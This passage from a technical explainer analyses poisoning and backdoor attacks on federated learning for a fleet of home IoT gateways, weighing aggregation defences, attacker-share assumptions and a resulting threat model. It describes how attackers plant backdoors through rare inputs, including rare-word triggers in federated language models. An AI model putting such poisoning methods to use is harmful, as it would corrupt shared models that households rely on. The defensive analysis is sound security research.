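and that this bound is tight, meaning that some problem and some rule with that $\kappa$ reach it. Inserting the best possible $\kappa$ gives back the factor of Allouah and colleagues. The guarantee requires $\kappa B^2$ to be below 1.

Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, had proved a tight bound for the case $B = 0$. They also list guaranteed coefficients for common rules, which give the following values. (The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each weight and averages the rest.)

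| Rule | $\kappa$ with 1% attackers | $\kappa$ with 10% attackers | Guarantee at 10% requires $B^2$ below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.01 | 0.125 | 8 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| Median | 4.1 | 5.1 | 0.20 |
| Krum | 6.1 | 6.8 | 0.15 |

The coefficients for the median and Krum stay large when there are almost no attackers, which is consistent with their failure when all clients are honest. But these are worst-case guarantees, and a rule may do much better on ordinary data. Centred clipping, described below, has a coefficient of about 24 for 100 clients with 10% attackers, yet it performed best among the robust rules in experiments by Karimireddy and colleagues.

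Ruan and colleagues also separate differences in data from the random noise of small batches. With momentum, each client sends a running average of its recent gradients, which smooths out the noise. With 17 honest clients, batches of one example and similar data, momentum brought the robust rules close to plain averaging. With batches of 64 and very different data, a gap remained with or without momentum, because momentum can't average away a difference that is the same in every round.

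### Ways to reduce the damage

In one remedy, called bucketing, the server puts the clients into small random groups, averages the updates in each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. In the example with −1, +1, −1, +1 and −1, the server might form two pairs and leave one client alone. Over all such groupings, the median of the three group averages is −1 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, so its long-run average is −0.2, the same as the true mean.

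Groups of size $s$ reduce the variance between the inputs by a factor of $s$, but one attacker contaminates a whole group. With 25 clients and 5 attackers, pairs give 13 groups, of which up to 5 (38%) contain an attacker. Groups of three give 9, and 5 contaminated groups are then a majority. Karimireddy and colleagues found that pairs were usually enough. On their non-IID data, accuracy was:

| Rule | No attack | No attack, with pairs | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, with pairs |
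|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.75% | 98.74% | 92.73% | 92.67% |
| Krum | 89.90% | 93.27% | 37.33% | 53.15% |
| Median | 80.36% | 95.59% | 64.27% | 78.60% |
| Geometric median | 82.60% | 97.34% | 78.93% | 91.17% |
| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.75% | 91.53% | 92.56% |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Grouping the updates into pairs made the geometric median nearly as good as plain averaging, but Krum remained very weak against the mimic attack.

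Centred clipping starts with a guess $v$ at the average, such as the previous round's result. It shortens any deviation from $v$ that is longer than a radius $\tau$, then averages:

$$v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v \rVert}\right)$$

Unlike the median, centered clipping gives every client some influence. With $v = 0$ and $\tau = 1$, it returns −0.2 for the five gateways, and an attacker who sends 50 counts only as +1. The radius $\tau$ is hard to choose and should depend on how much honest clients differ. A small radius reduces the influence of unusual homes, while a large one gives attackers more influence. Karimireddy and colleagues used one simple formula throughout, which worked well, but they describe a self-adjusting radius as an open problem.

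The unavoidable error in the lower bounds disappears if one model can fit every honest client's data, which makes $G$ zero, provided that $B$ is not too large for the number of attackers. Honest gradients then shrink towards zero during training, so an attacker who keeps sending large ones increasingly stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues expect this exception to apply to most modern networks, which have more than enough weights to fit their training data.

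A small model on a device such as a glass-break sensor may not fit the sounds of every home. A bigger model doesn't help when the same traffic means different things in different homes. Letting each client keep part of the model to itself may help, and *Partially Personalized Federated Learning* (2023) proves that one such design is robust even when the clients' data differ.

Training a separate model for each type of device, as DÏoT does, should also make honest updates more alike, but attackers can more easily outnumber the honest devices in these smaller groups.

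### Backdoors aimed at rare inputs

An attacker who wants a lasting backdoor can choose inputs that honest clients rarely see. *Attack of the Tails* calls these edge cases and defines them as examples whose probability under the normal data is at most a small number $p$. It excludes inputs with zero probability because completely unfamiliar data are easier to recognise than rare data.

If one home in a thousand still owns a discontinued door lock, a training round with 1,000 gateways includes about one honest owner. An attacker with 1% of the fleet has ten gateways in the round and can train all of them to accept malicious traffic from that lock. These gateways outnumber those of honest owners by about ten to one. The other 989 gateways have no data about the lock, so their training corrects the backdoor only by accident.

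*Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) applies the idea to language models. Training changes a word's embedding, the row of numbers that represents it, only when the word occurs in the training data. An attacker who ties the backdoor to a rare word can therefore expect honest clients to change its embedding very little. The rest of the model keeps changing, so the attack also trains the trigger to work with different versions of the model.

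An unusual update is weak evidence of such a backdoor, because the one honest owner of the lock also sends an unusual update. If the server rejects both updates, it stops the attacker, but the model doesn't learn how a healthy lock behaves.

### When a filter excludes honest households

*Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, a 2020 survey, notes that an update that looks defective can come from a software bug, a transmission error, an attacker or a client whose data are legitimately different. A filter that measures only distance treats all four alike. FLAME, for example, flagged many honest clients in the BackFed benchmark.

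Households whose updates are rejected end up with a less accurate detector. Suppose 2% of homes have medical equipment with unusual traffic, and the filter discards their updates. The detector might then classify 99% of traffic correctly in ordinary homes but only 60% in these. Its average accuracy across all homes would still be 98.2%, so the maker may not notice the problem. The homes with medical equipment would get frequent false alarms, or a detector that misses attacks on that equipment.

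The maker can look for this harm by reporting results separately for different kinds of household. Dang and colleagues recommend including differences between clients in any evaluation. Such reporting requires test data from unusual homes, which are hard to collect if the traffic never leaves the house. A server that checks updates against a trusted data set has the same difficulty. If the trusted traffic includes no medical equipment, the server may treat updates from homes that have some as suspect.

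An attacker may also cause unequal treatment deliberately. *Fairis* (2026) describes attacks that keep overall accuracy close to normal while making the model worse for a particular group. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean guard against updates that are unusually large or far from the others, but the updates in these attacks are neither. *Fairis* therefore proposes weighting updates by a direct measure of fairness. This could catch attacks that distance-based defenses miss, but the maker must decide in advance which groups to compare.

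All this makes strict filtering a poor default for a varied fleet with few attackers. If 0.1% of gateways are malicious and the filter rejects 5% of honest ones, it discards about 50 honest updates for every malicious one, even if it never misses an attacker. (Differences between clients can hinder attackers as well, so they do not always favour the attacker.)

### Slow and absent devices

A server that waits for every client is only as fast as the slowest one. If it drops slow clients, the model learns mainly from fast, well-connected devices. The server can also train asynchronously, accepting each update when it arrives, even if the client started from an old version of the model.

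Suppose the right value for a weight is 1 and its value in the shared model is 0. A battery-powered sensor downloads the model, computes an update of +0.5 and loses its connection. By the time it reconnects, other sensors have brought the weight to 0.9, so the late update, which was correct for the old model, overshoots to 1.4. It also looks suspicious because it is much larger than fresh updates, which are around +0.05.

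*SecureAFL* (2026) notes that delays add noise of this kind and make honest and malicious updates harder to tell apart. An attacker can exploit this by making a harmful update look late. Dang and colleagues add that asynchronous training increases the risk of replayed updates and makes it harder to trace an anomaly to its source. If the server applies updates one at a time, it also has no group to compare them with, so taking the median would not filter out a harmful one.

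According to *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* (Cox and Chen, 2024), most robust systems avoid these problems by training in synchronised rounds. The paper's own server waits for a minimum number of updates on the latest model, so that it has a group to compare, and then also uses late ones. Under two kinds of attack, it reached up to 1.54 and 1.75 times the accuracy of earlier asynchronous methods. *SecureAFL* instead estimates the updates of absent clients and takes the median of the estimated and received updates. If the estimates are based on each client's past behaviour, they would be poor for a gateway that takes part once in 1,000 rounds.

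A simpler precaution is to have each client sign its update together with the version number of the model it started from. The server can then recognise replays and reject updates that are too old. The gateways are always plugged in, so a limit of a few hours would exclude few of them. But a sensor that connects only once a week to save its battery would always exceed that limit, so a home full of such sensors would contribute nothing to the model.

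## The attackers that research assumes, and how realistic they are

Many poisoning experiments assume that the attacker already controls 20% of the devices, and measure the resulting damage. In the gateway fleet, that would mean taking over 200,000 boxes in people's homes. The results matter to a real manufacturer only if an attacker could plausibly do that.

### The settings of an attack

When an attacker poisons a central training set, the outcome depends mainly on how much of the data they control. In federated learning, it also depends on how many clients the attacker controls, how many clients the server selects in each round, what the attacker knows about the model, and whether they attack once or repeatedly.

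If the attacker controls a share $p$ of a large fleet and the server selects $n$ clients at random, the probability that a round includes at least one attacker is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If an attacker controls 1% of the fleet and each round uses 50 randomly chosen clients, a round has a 39% chance of including at least one compromised client. If every client takes part in every round, as in many experiments, a single compromised client raises that chance to 100%.

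Assumptions about what the attacker knows vary just as much. Of the eight model-poisoning attacks that Zhang and colleagues describe in detail, six rely on other clients' updates, which the attacker either intercepts from honest clients or shares among compromised ones. The other two, which send random noise or reverse the sign of an honest update, need no outside information, but aggregation rules such as Krum and the median stop them fairly easily. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider waiting for honest clients' updates impractical, because the attacker then depends on the slowest client and may miss the deadline for sending its own.

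Poisoning a model repeatedly is harder when the fleet is large. If the server picks 50 of a million gateways in each round, a given gateway takes part once in 20,000 rounds on average, so it has about a 5% chance of being picked at all in a training run of 1,000 rounds. An attacker can keep poisoning the model only by controlling many gateways, each of which will probably contribute at most once.

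### Intrusion detection with a few dozen clients

Experiments on IoT traffic tend to use very small fleets. *FedMADE* (Sun, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) used traffic recorded from a network of 105 real IoT devices, with the 63 devices that had been attacked serving as clients. Either all clients or a random half took part in each round. In the data-poisoning tests, the attacker controlled 5% to 40% of the clients and changed the labels on their traffic. In the model-poisoning tests, the attacker controlled 5% of the clients and multiplied their model weights by 5 to 40.

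Five percent of 63 clients is three. If 31 clients take part in a round, there is an 88% chance that at least one of those three is among them. If all clients have equal amounts of data, three that multiply their weights by 40 count for twice as much in a plain average as the 60 honest ones combined. A limit on the size of updates would remove most of this advantage, but these tests used plain averaging as the comparison.

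In this defence, the server tests each client's model on ten labelled examples of each kind of traffic and gives more weight to models that recognise all the kinds. With 35% of clients compromised, plain averaging classified 94.4% of attack traffic correctly but only 23.2% of benign traffic. The defence raised these figures to 98.2% and 98.4%. Benign traffic made up 2.35% of the recordings, which may be why its classification was so easy to corrupt. In a real home nearly all traffic is benign, so the attacker might find it easier to hide an attack than to cause false alarms.

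Attacks on web interfaces affected only three of the 63 devices, so the honest clients with data on them were as few as the attackers in the 5% test. The server can tell the two groups apart because it has labelled examples of web attacks, which a device manufacturer would not have for a new kind of malware.

*SecureDyn-FL* (Soomro, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) used an even smaller fleet of 20 simulated clients. The clients shared traffic from nine commercial IoT devices infected with Mirai and a similar program, BASHLITE. The attacker controlled two, four, six or ten clients (10% to 50%). At 50%, with data that differed between clients, accuracy on the targeted class was 1.5% without a defence and 99.5% with the paper's defence. The paper's security argument requires fewer than half of the clients to be malicious, so only the experiment supports the result at 50%.

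They also assume that malicious clients do not cooperate, which is odd given such high shares of malicious clients. Anyone who has taken over half of a fleet almost certainly did it with one piece of malware, which can give every device the same instructions. The tests therefore assume less coordination than a real botnet would have, as well as a far larger share of malicious clients than is realistic for most fleets.

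Sun and colleagues acknowledge that smaller shares of attackers are more practical and say they went up to 40% to test severe conditions. That is a fair reason, but the small number of clients also limits how low the share can go. With 20 clients, one attacker is already 5%. Testing a share of 0.1% takes at least 1,000 clients, and 0.01% takes at least 10,000.

### The case for much smaller attackers

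Shejwalkar and colleagues set out the gap between research and practice in numbers. They looked at earlier work on untargeted attacks, which lower a model's accuracy in general, and compared it with large systems that train on phones and similar devices:

| Setting | Earlier research | What they consider practical |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | 50 to 100 | Thousands to ten billion |
| Clients in each round | All | A small fraction |
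| Compromised share, data poisoning | 20% to 50% | At most 0.1% |
| Compromised share, model poisoning | 20% to 50% | At most 0.01% |
| Poisoned examples on each compromised client | About as many as an honest client holds | Up to 100 times as many |

Their main example is Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations. An attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million Android devices. The practical ranges come from earlier descriptions of production systems and from discussion among experts at a Google workshop in 2020. They are informed judgements rather than counts of compromised devices.

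Two kinds of attacker remain after the combinations judged implausible are excluded. The first corrupts the data on some devices once, before training starts, and never sees the model. The second has broken into the devices, reads the model whenever the server selects one of them, and adjusts the false updates from round to round. The ceiling on how many devices are affected is ten times lower for the second attacker, because breaking into a device takes more access than corrupting its data.

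They rule out an attacker who can see the model but only poisons data. They argue that an attacker must control many devices to see the model in most rounds, and that anyone with that much control would do better to falsify updates. They add that, for a phone keyboard, the model in use differs from the one being trained.

This argument is weaker for the gateways. An attacker can buy one gateway, read its detector, and poison the data of thousands of other gateways through hijacked weather stations. This copy of the detector may be a few versions old, but the attacker can still use it to learn which traffic the detector accepts. The hijacked stations can also change their behaviour every day. Repeated, well-informed data poisoning therefore looks realistic here, even though the attacker controls only one gateway.

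Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely among organisations such as banks and hospitals, because the attacker would have to stay inside a professionally maintained system for a long time, or a partner would have to break a contract. The IoT experiments with 20 or 63 clients involve a similar number of clients, but these are cheap devices like those in the other setting.

### How well plain averaging held up

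The most surprising claim by Shejwalkar and colleagues is that plain averaging, with no defence at all, is highly robust in practice. But their figures for the handwriting task FEMNIST conflict. In their introduction, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 73.4% when 0.01% of clients sent false updates, while poisoned data lowered it by only 2 points. In their results section, accuracy started at 82.3% and fell by about 2 points with false updates and 5 with poisoned data. A loss of 10 points would be hard to call robust, and the conflict leaves it unclear which attack did more harm on this task.

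Their accuracy measure also favours the server, because they report the highest accuracy the model reached in any training round. Against plain averaging, their attacker multiplies a false update by a constant such as $10^{20}$, and one such update is enough to ruin the model and stop further learning.

On FEMNIST, the server selected 50 of 34,000 clients in each of 500 rounds. With 0.01% of clients compromised, a round includes an attacker about 0.5% of the time, so the first attacker appears after 200 rounds on average. The reported accuracy is therefore probably that of the best model before the attacker appeared. A manufacturer that keeps old versions could still ship this model, but could not improve it until it found and removed the attacker. With 0.1% compromised, the first attacker would appear after about 20 rounds.

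The test fleets were also small for such low shares. The photograph task had 1,000 clients, and 0.01% of 1,000 is a tenth of a client, so the share cannot refer to a fixed group of devices. It presumably measures how often an attacker turned up in a round.

The evidence for limiting the size of updates is much better. The limit prevents any single update from ruining the model, and with realistic shares of malicious clients, accuracy losses stayed within one percentage point. It also takes little computation, because it only needs the length of each update. Multi-Krum has to compare every pair of updates, which means about 12.5 million comparisons for a round with 5,000 clients.

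The size limit lets slow poisoning through. When Shejwalkar and colleagues continued training for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending false updates, models protected by Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean lost no accuracy, while those protected by the size limit lost up to 5 points. This result matters to a maker that retrains its detector for years.

Capping how much data each client can contribute helps defend against poisoned data. The strongest of these attacks used 20,000 to 50,000 false examples on each compromised client, while an honest client held about 20 to 50. When the attacker was limited to 100 times the honest amount, the attacks had almost no effect on servers with a robust rule.

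### Backdoors need a separate answer

All these results concern untargeted attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues chose them because a competitor might want to make a rival's product slightly worse for everyone, and because the victim may not notice. A maker whose model reaches 80% accuracy doesn't know that it could have reached 85%. The gateway makers face the same problem, since they can detect a sudden drop by testing on laboratory traffic, but not a missed improvement.

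A botnet author would prefer a backdoor, which does not affect accuracy on other traffic. The limits on how many devices an attacker can control still apply, because devices are just as hard to break into whatever the purpose, but the accuracy results do not carry over. In the word-prediction experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, controlling 0.01% of the users was enough for a backdoor that worked half the time under plain averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues accept the same share as practical for model poisoning. They also say in their appendix, citing earlier work on rare inputs, that simple data poisoning can insert a backdoor despite advanced defences.

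Chen and colleagues tested backdoors under conditions that they consider practical. They used 100 clients and let the attacker control 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% or 10% of them. In each round, the server selected ten clients at random and used plain averaging without a defence. They trained for 500 or 2,000 rounds on two image tasks, two text tasks and two tabular tasks (shopping records and hospital records).

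In their practical setting, clients held different mixes of data, some computed more slowly and some failed to upload their updates. In the ideal setting, the data were evenly mixed and every device worked equally well, except that the handwriting data kept their original division among writers. Chen and colleagues scored a backdoor by its average success over the last tenth of training:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{0.1\,T}\sum_{t > 0.9\,T} a_t$$

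Here $T$ is the number of rounds and $a_t$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor works after round $t$. A backdoor that alternates between 10% and 90% scores 50%, but an experimenter who measured only the last round could report 90%.

Under ideal conditions, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the tasks. Under practical conditions, the results depended on the task:

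| Task | What happened under practical conditions |
|---|---|
| Hospital records | The attack on rare inputs still worked; model replacement, Neurotoxin and a backdoor divided among several clients became much weaker |
| Shopping records | The divided backdoor worked well at one compromised share, but accuracy on ordinary inputs collapsed; model replacement largely failed |
| Photographs, news articles and film reviews | Several attacks still worked very well |

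More compromised clients did not always make an attack stronger. On several tasks, even successful backdoors also varied a lot from round to round.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of random selection. According to the appendix, the two settings differ only in data, devices and connections, and random selection applies to all the attacks. Differences between clients may therefore explain most of the weakening. Model replacement was also at a disadvantage because Chen and colleagues rule out enlarged updates, which damage ordinary accuracy and would give the attacker away. They do not list the attacks' exact settings, so it is hard to tell how strong their version was.

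Their practical attacker also controls a much larger share of devices than the one Shejwalkar and colleagues propose. The range of 1% to 10% is 100 to 1,000 times the latter's 0.01% ceiling for model poisoning. In a network of a million gateways, that is 10,000 to 100,000 compromised gateways, compared with at most 100.

### Two calculations about random selection

Chen and colleagues support their case with two calculations, both of which need some correction. In the first, an attack needs at least four malicious clients among the ten selected from 100. If $m$ clients are malicious, the probability that exactly $x$ of them are in the round is

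$$P(x) = \frac{\binom{m}{x}\binom{100-m}{10-x}}{\binom{100}{10}}$$

The paper states that an attacker must control 71 clients for the server to pick at least four of them in a round with 99% probability, but the formula gives 69. The figure of 71 would be correct if the server could pick the same client twice in one round, which it would not do.

The difference of two clients hardly matters, but the 99% requirement does. An attacker with ten compromised clients gets four or more into 0.8% of rounds, or about 16 rounds in a training run of 2,000. An attack that needs four compromised clients only occasionally is therefore much easier than one that needs them in nearly every round.

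The second calculation concerns an attack that lasts five rounds. Each client has a 10% chance of selection each round, so the probability that one particular client is selected five times in a row is $0.1^5$, or 0.001%, which they call almost impossible. But if ten of the 100 clients are compromised and any of them will do, each round includes at least one with probability 67%, and five given rounds in a row all do with probability 13%. In 2,000 rounds, such streaks would occur dozens of times.

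In a large fleet with few attackers, long streaks of rounds that include an attacker are rare. If 0.1% of gateways are compromised and each round uses 50, the probability that five given rounds all include a compromised gateway is about one in 3.6 million. Chen and colleagues' conclusion therefore fits such a fleet better than it fits the simulation they use to illustrate it.

### What the platforms offer

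Device makers rarely write their own federated learning software, so the defences they use depend partly on what existing platforms provide. Chen and colleagues compiled a table of 14 platforms from companies and universities. Only three list a robust aggregation rule: IBM's platform, Alibaba's FederatedScope and Flower, which began at Cambridge. All three offer Krum, and FederatedScope and Flower also offer Bulyan, a stricter relative of Krum. Seven of the 14 list secure aggregation.

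IBM's platform and Flower list both secure aggregation and Krum, but a device maker can't simply switch both on, because secure aggregation hides the individual updates that Krum compares. In the table, six of the 14 entries are only simulators. The other eight can run a real product, and two of those list a robust rule.

These figures describe what a platform advertises, but a company can add its own rule or leave a built-in one switched off. The table also omits client authentication and attestation, which do the most to keep the share of compromised clients low.

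The platforms may be slightly better protected than they appear, because 12 of them list differential privacy, which usually limits the size of updates. A maker who switches it on for privacy may therefore also get the defence that Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend against poisoning. This depends on the method, since a version that adds noise for each training example on the client gives the server no control over a false update.

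### From a phone keyboard to a fleet of gateways

The low ceilings rest on several features of a phone keyboard, and the gateways share only some of them. The most obvious difference is size:

| Compromised share | Keyboard with a billion installations | A million gateways |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 1,000 |
| 5% | 50 million | 50,000 |
| 20% | 200 million | 200,000 |

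Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker can buy a suitable phone for about 25 dollars, so buying 0.01% of the keyboard's clients would cost 2.5 million dollars. If a gateway costs 80 dollars, the same share of the gateway fleet would cost 8,000 dollars, and 0.1% would cost 80,000, which an ordinary criminal group could pay. Buying 5% would cost 4 million dollars, and the maker might notice 50,000 gateways that serve no normal household. For small fleets, the ceiling of 0.01% is therefore too low if it is based on the price of devices.

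After the purchase, an attacker on phones still has to avoid malware scanners and keep up with an app whose training tasks change often. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that engineers who can do this could earn more from stolen passwords, advertising fraud or ransomware. A gateway probably runs the same training task for years and has no malware scanner apart from its own detector, so maintaining the attack should take less work.

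The argument that the engineers could use their time better is still reasonable. An attacker who controls a gateway can switch off its detector without any machine learning. Poisoning is worth the trouble only for its effect on homes the attacker doesn't control. It is therefore attractive to someone who controls a few thousand gateways and wants to infect devices behind the rest, but much less so to someone who already controls most of the fleet.

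Shared firmware weakens the cost argument further. The keyboard runs on phones from many manufacturers, with different chips and Android versions, while the gateways may all run one firmware image. If that image contains a flaw that an attacker can exploit over the internet, each gateway after the first costs almost nothing to take over. If finding the flaw and writing a reliable attack costs 500,000 dollars, that cost spread over 200,000 gateways is 2.50 dollars each.

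The compromised share then depends on how many gateways the attacker can reach and how quickly the maker repairs them. It is likely to be either close to zero or very large, so an average such as 0.1% describes neither situation well. A fleet that installs updates automatically might be exposed for a few days, while training a new version takes one to ten days in typical systems. A maker that suspends training as soon as it learns of a serious flaw could therefore avoid much of the danger, provided it learns before the attacker has used the flaw.

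Attestation is the remaining difference. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator can detect fake clients, for example with Android's SafetyNet service, which checks whether a phone's software is genuine. They argue that a company with millions of fake accounts should fix that before it uses federated learning. This is good advice, but their upper limits on the compromised share apply only to fleets that have such checks. A gateway maker that gave each device its own key at the factory comes close to meeting this condition. If all devices use the same password, the compromised share has no meaningful upper limit, because the attacker can invent as many clients as the server will accept.

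### What botnets show

Real botnets give some idea of how many devices attackers can control. In June 2025, the FBI warned the public about BADBOX 2.0, a botnet of millions of infected consumer devices such as TV boxes and digital projectors. Google sued the botnet's alleged operators the following month and put the number of infected devices at more than ten million. Many of the devices already had malware when their owners bought them. Neither the FBI nor Google described an attack on federated learning.

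Ten million devices would be 1% of a fleet of a billion, ten times the ceiling for data poisoning. But these were uncertified Android devices without Google's usual security checks, so they are weak evidence of how many phones in the keyboard's fleet an attacker could control. The same number of infected devices would be a larger share of a smaller fleet. Two million would be 0.2% of a billion devices and 20% of ten million, but only if all of them were clients in that fleet.

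Usually, hardly any devices in a fleet are infected. Soomro and colleagues cite a forecast of more than 55.7 billion IoT devices by 2025. If ten million infections were spread evenly over that many devices, a fleet of a million would contain about 180 infected ones, or 0.018%. Even if the forecast was twice the true number, the share would stay below 0.04%. This is close to the range that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose, although they used a different method.

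However, infections are unevenly distributed because malware spreads through particular flaws, passwords and suppliers. Most products may have almost no infected devices while a few have many, so a botnet's total size is poor evidence about any one fleet. The maker needs to know whether the weakness that the malware uses is present in its own product or in the devices behind it.

The devices behind the gateway deserve more attention in these estimates. BADBOX 2.0 contradicts DÏoT's assumption that devices are clean when first sold. If one brand of TV box leaves the factory infected, nearly every home that owns it supplies malicious traffic to the model for that brand. The poisoned share for that model may approach 100% without the attacker compromising a single gateway. The median and other rules that rely on an honest majority don't help when most contributions are poisoned.

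### A threat model for the gateways

The maker of the gateways can now write down an attacker to design against. Suppose the server selects 50 gateways in each round and limits every update to a length of 0.5. One malicious gateway can then move a given weight by 0.5/50 = 0.01. To move it by 0.3, the attacker needs 30 such updates:

| Compromised share | Gateways | Rounds with at least one attacker | Average number of rounds to move one weight by 0.3 |
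|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.5% | 6,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 4.9% | 600 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 39% | 60 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 92% | 12 |
| 20% | 200,000 | Practically all | 3 |

The last column assumes that honest gateways never pull the weight back, which favors the attacker. This assumption is much less realistic over 600 rounds than over three, because the honest gateways have far more time to correct the weight.

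If attackers control 0.1% of gateways, plain averaging is not an option, because an attacker who can send updates of any size would ruin the model or plant a backdoor within about 20 rounds. Limiting the size of updates and the amount of data each gateway can claim to have is probably enough to maintain accuracy. A stricter filter could reject updates from unusual households in every round, even though no attacker would be present in 95% of rounds.

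When 5% of devices are compromised, the attacker is present in nearly every round and a robust rule starts to be worth using. The share also determines how strict the rule must be. A trimmed mean has to drop as many values from each end as there may be compromised devices in a round. At 5%, a round of 50 devices includes 2.5 compromised ones on average, and more than eight in fewer than one round in 1,000. The server would therefore drop eight values from each end, or 16 of the 50. At 0.1%, the number is even less likely to exceed two, so the server can drop two from each end and keep 46.

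If 20% of devices are compromised, ending the attack matters more than the choice of rule. The maker needs a way to suspend training, return to an older model and repair the firmware. It should prepare for this case even if it seems unlikely, because a single flaw could raise the compromised share of the fleet from 0.01% to 20% in a few days.

When the size of each update is limited, the number of clients per round matters less than it seems. With 1,000 gateways in each round instead of 50, an attacker with 0.1% of the fleet is present in 63% of rounds instead of 4.9%. But each malicious update then counts for a twentieth as much, so moving the weight still takes 600 rounds. This agrees with experiments by Shejwalkar and colleagues, in which the number of clients per round noticeably affected only false updates under plain averaging. The maker can therefore choose the number to suit its servers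 and privacy protection.

The maker should assume that the attacker owns a gateway and has read the detector on it. The maker should therefore test its defences with attacks designed to get past them. It should also assume that the attacker keeps trying for as long as training continues and aims to plant a backdoor. A good score on ordinary traffic would then not be enough to justify releasing a new version. The maker would also have to test the new version on known malware and compare its alarms with the old version's, and even this could miss a backdoor for malware that nobody has seen yet.

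If the fleet trains a separate model for each type of device, the maker should also set the assumed share of malicious clients separately for each model. Suppose 1,000 malicious gateways all have, or pretend to have, a weather station that 20,000 homes own. They then make up 5% of the clients for its model instead of 0.1%, and the probability that a round includes at least one of them rises from 4.9% to 92%, without the attacker compromising any more devices. For a device with only a few thousand owners, the maker may do better to buy ten of the devices and train that model in the laboratory.
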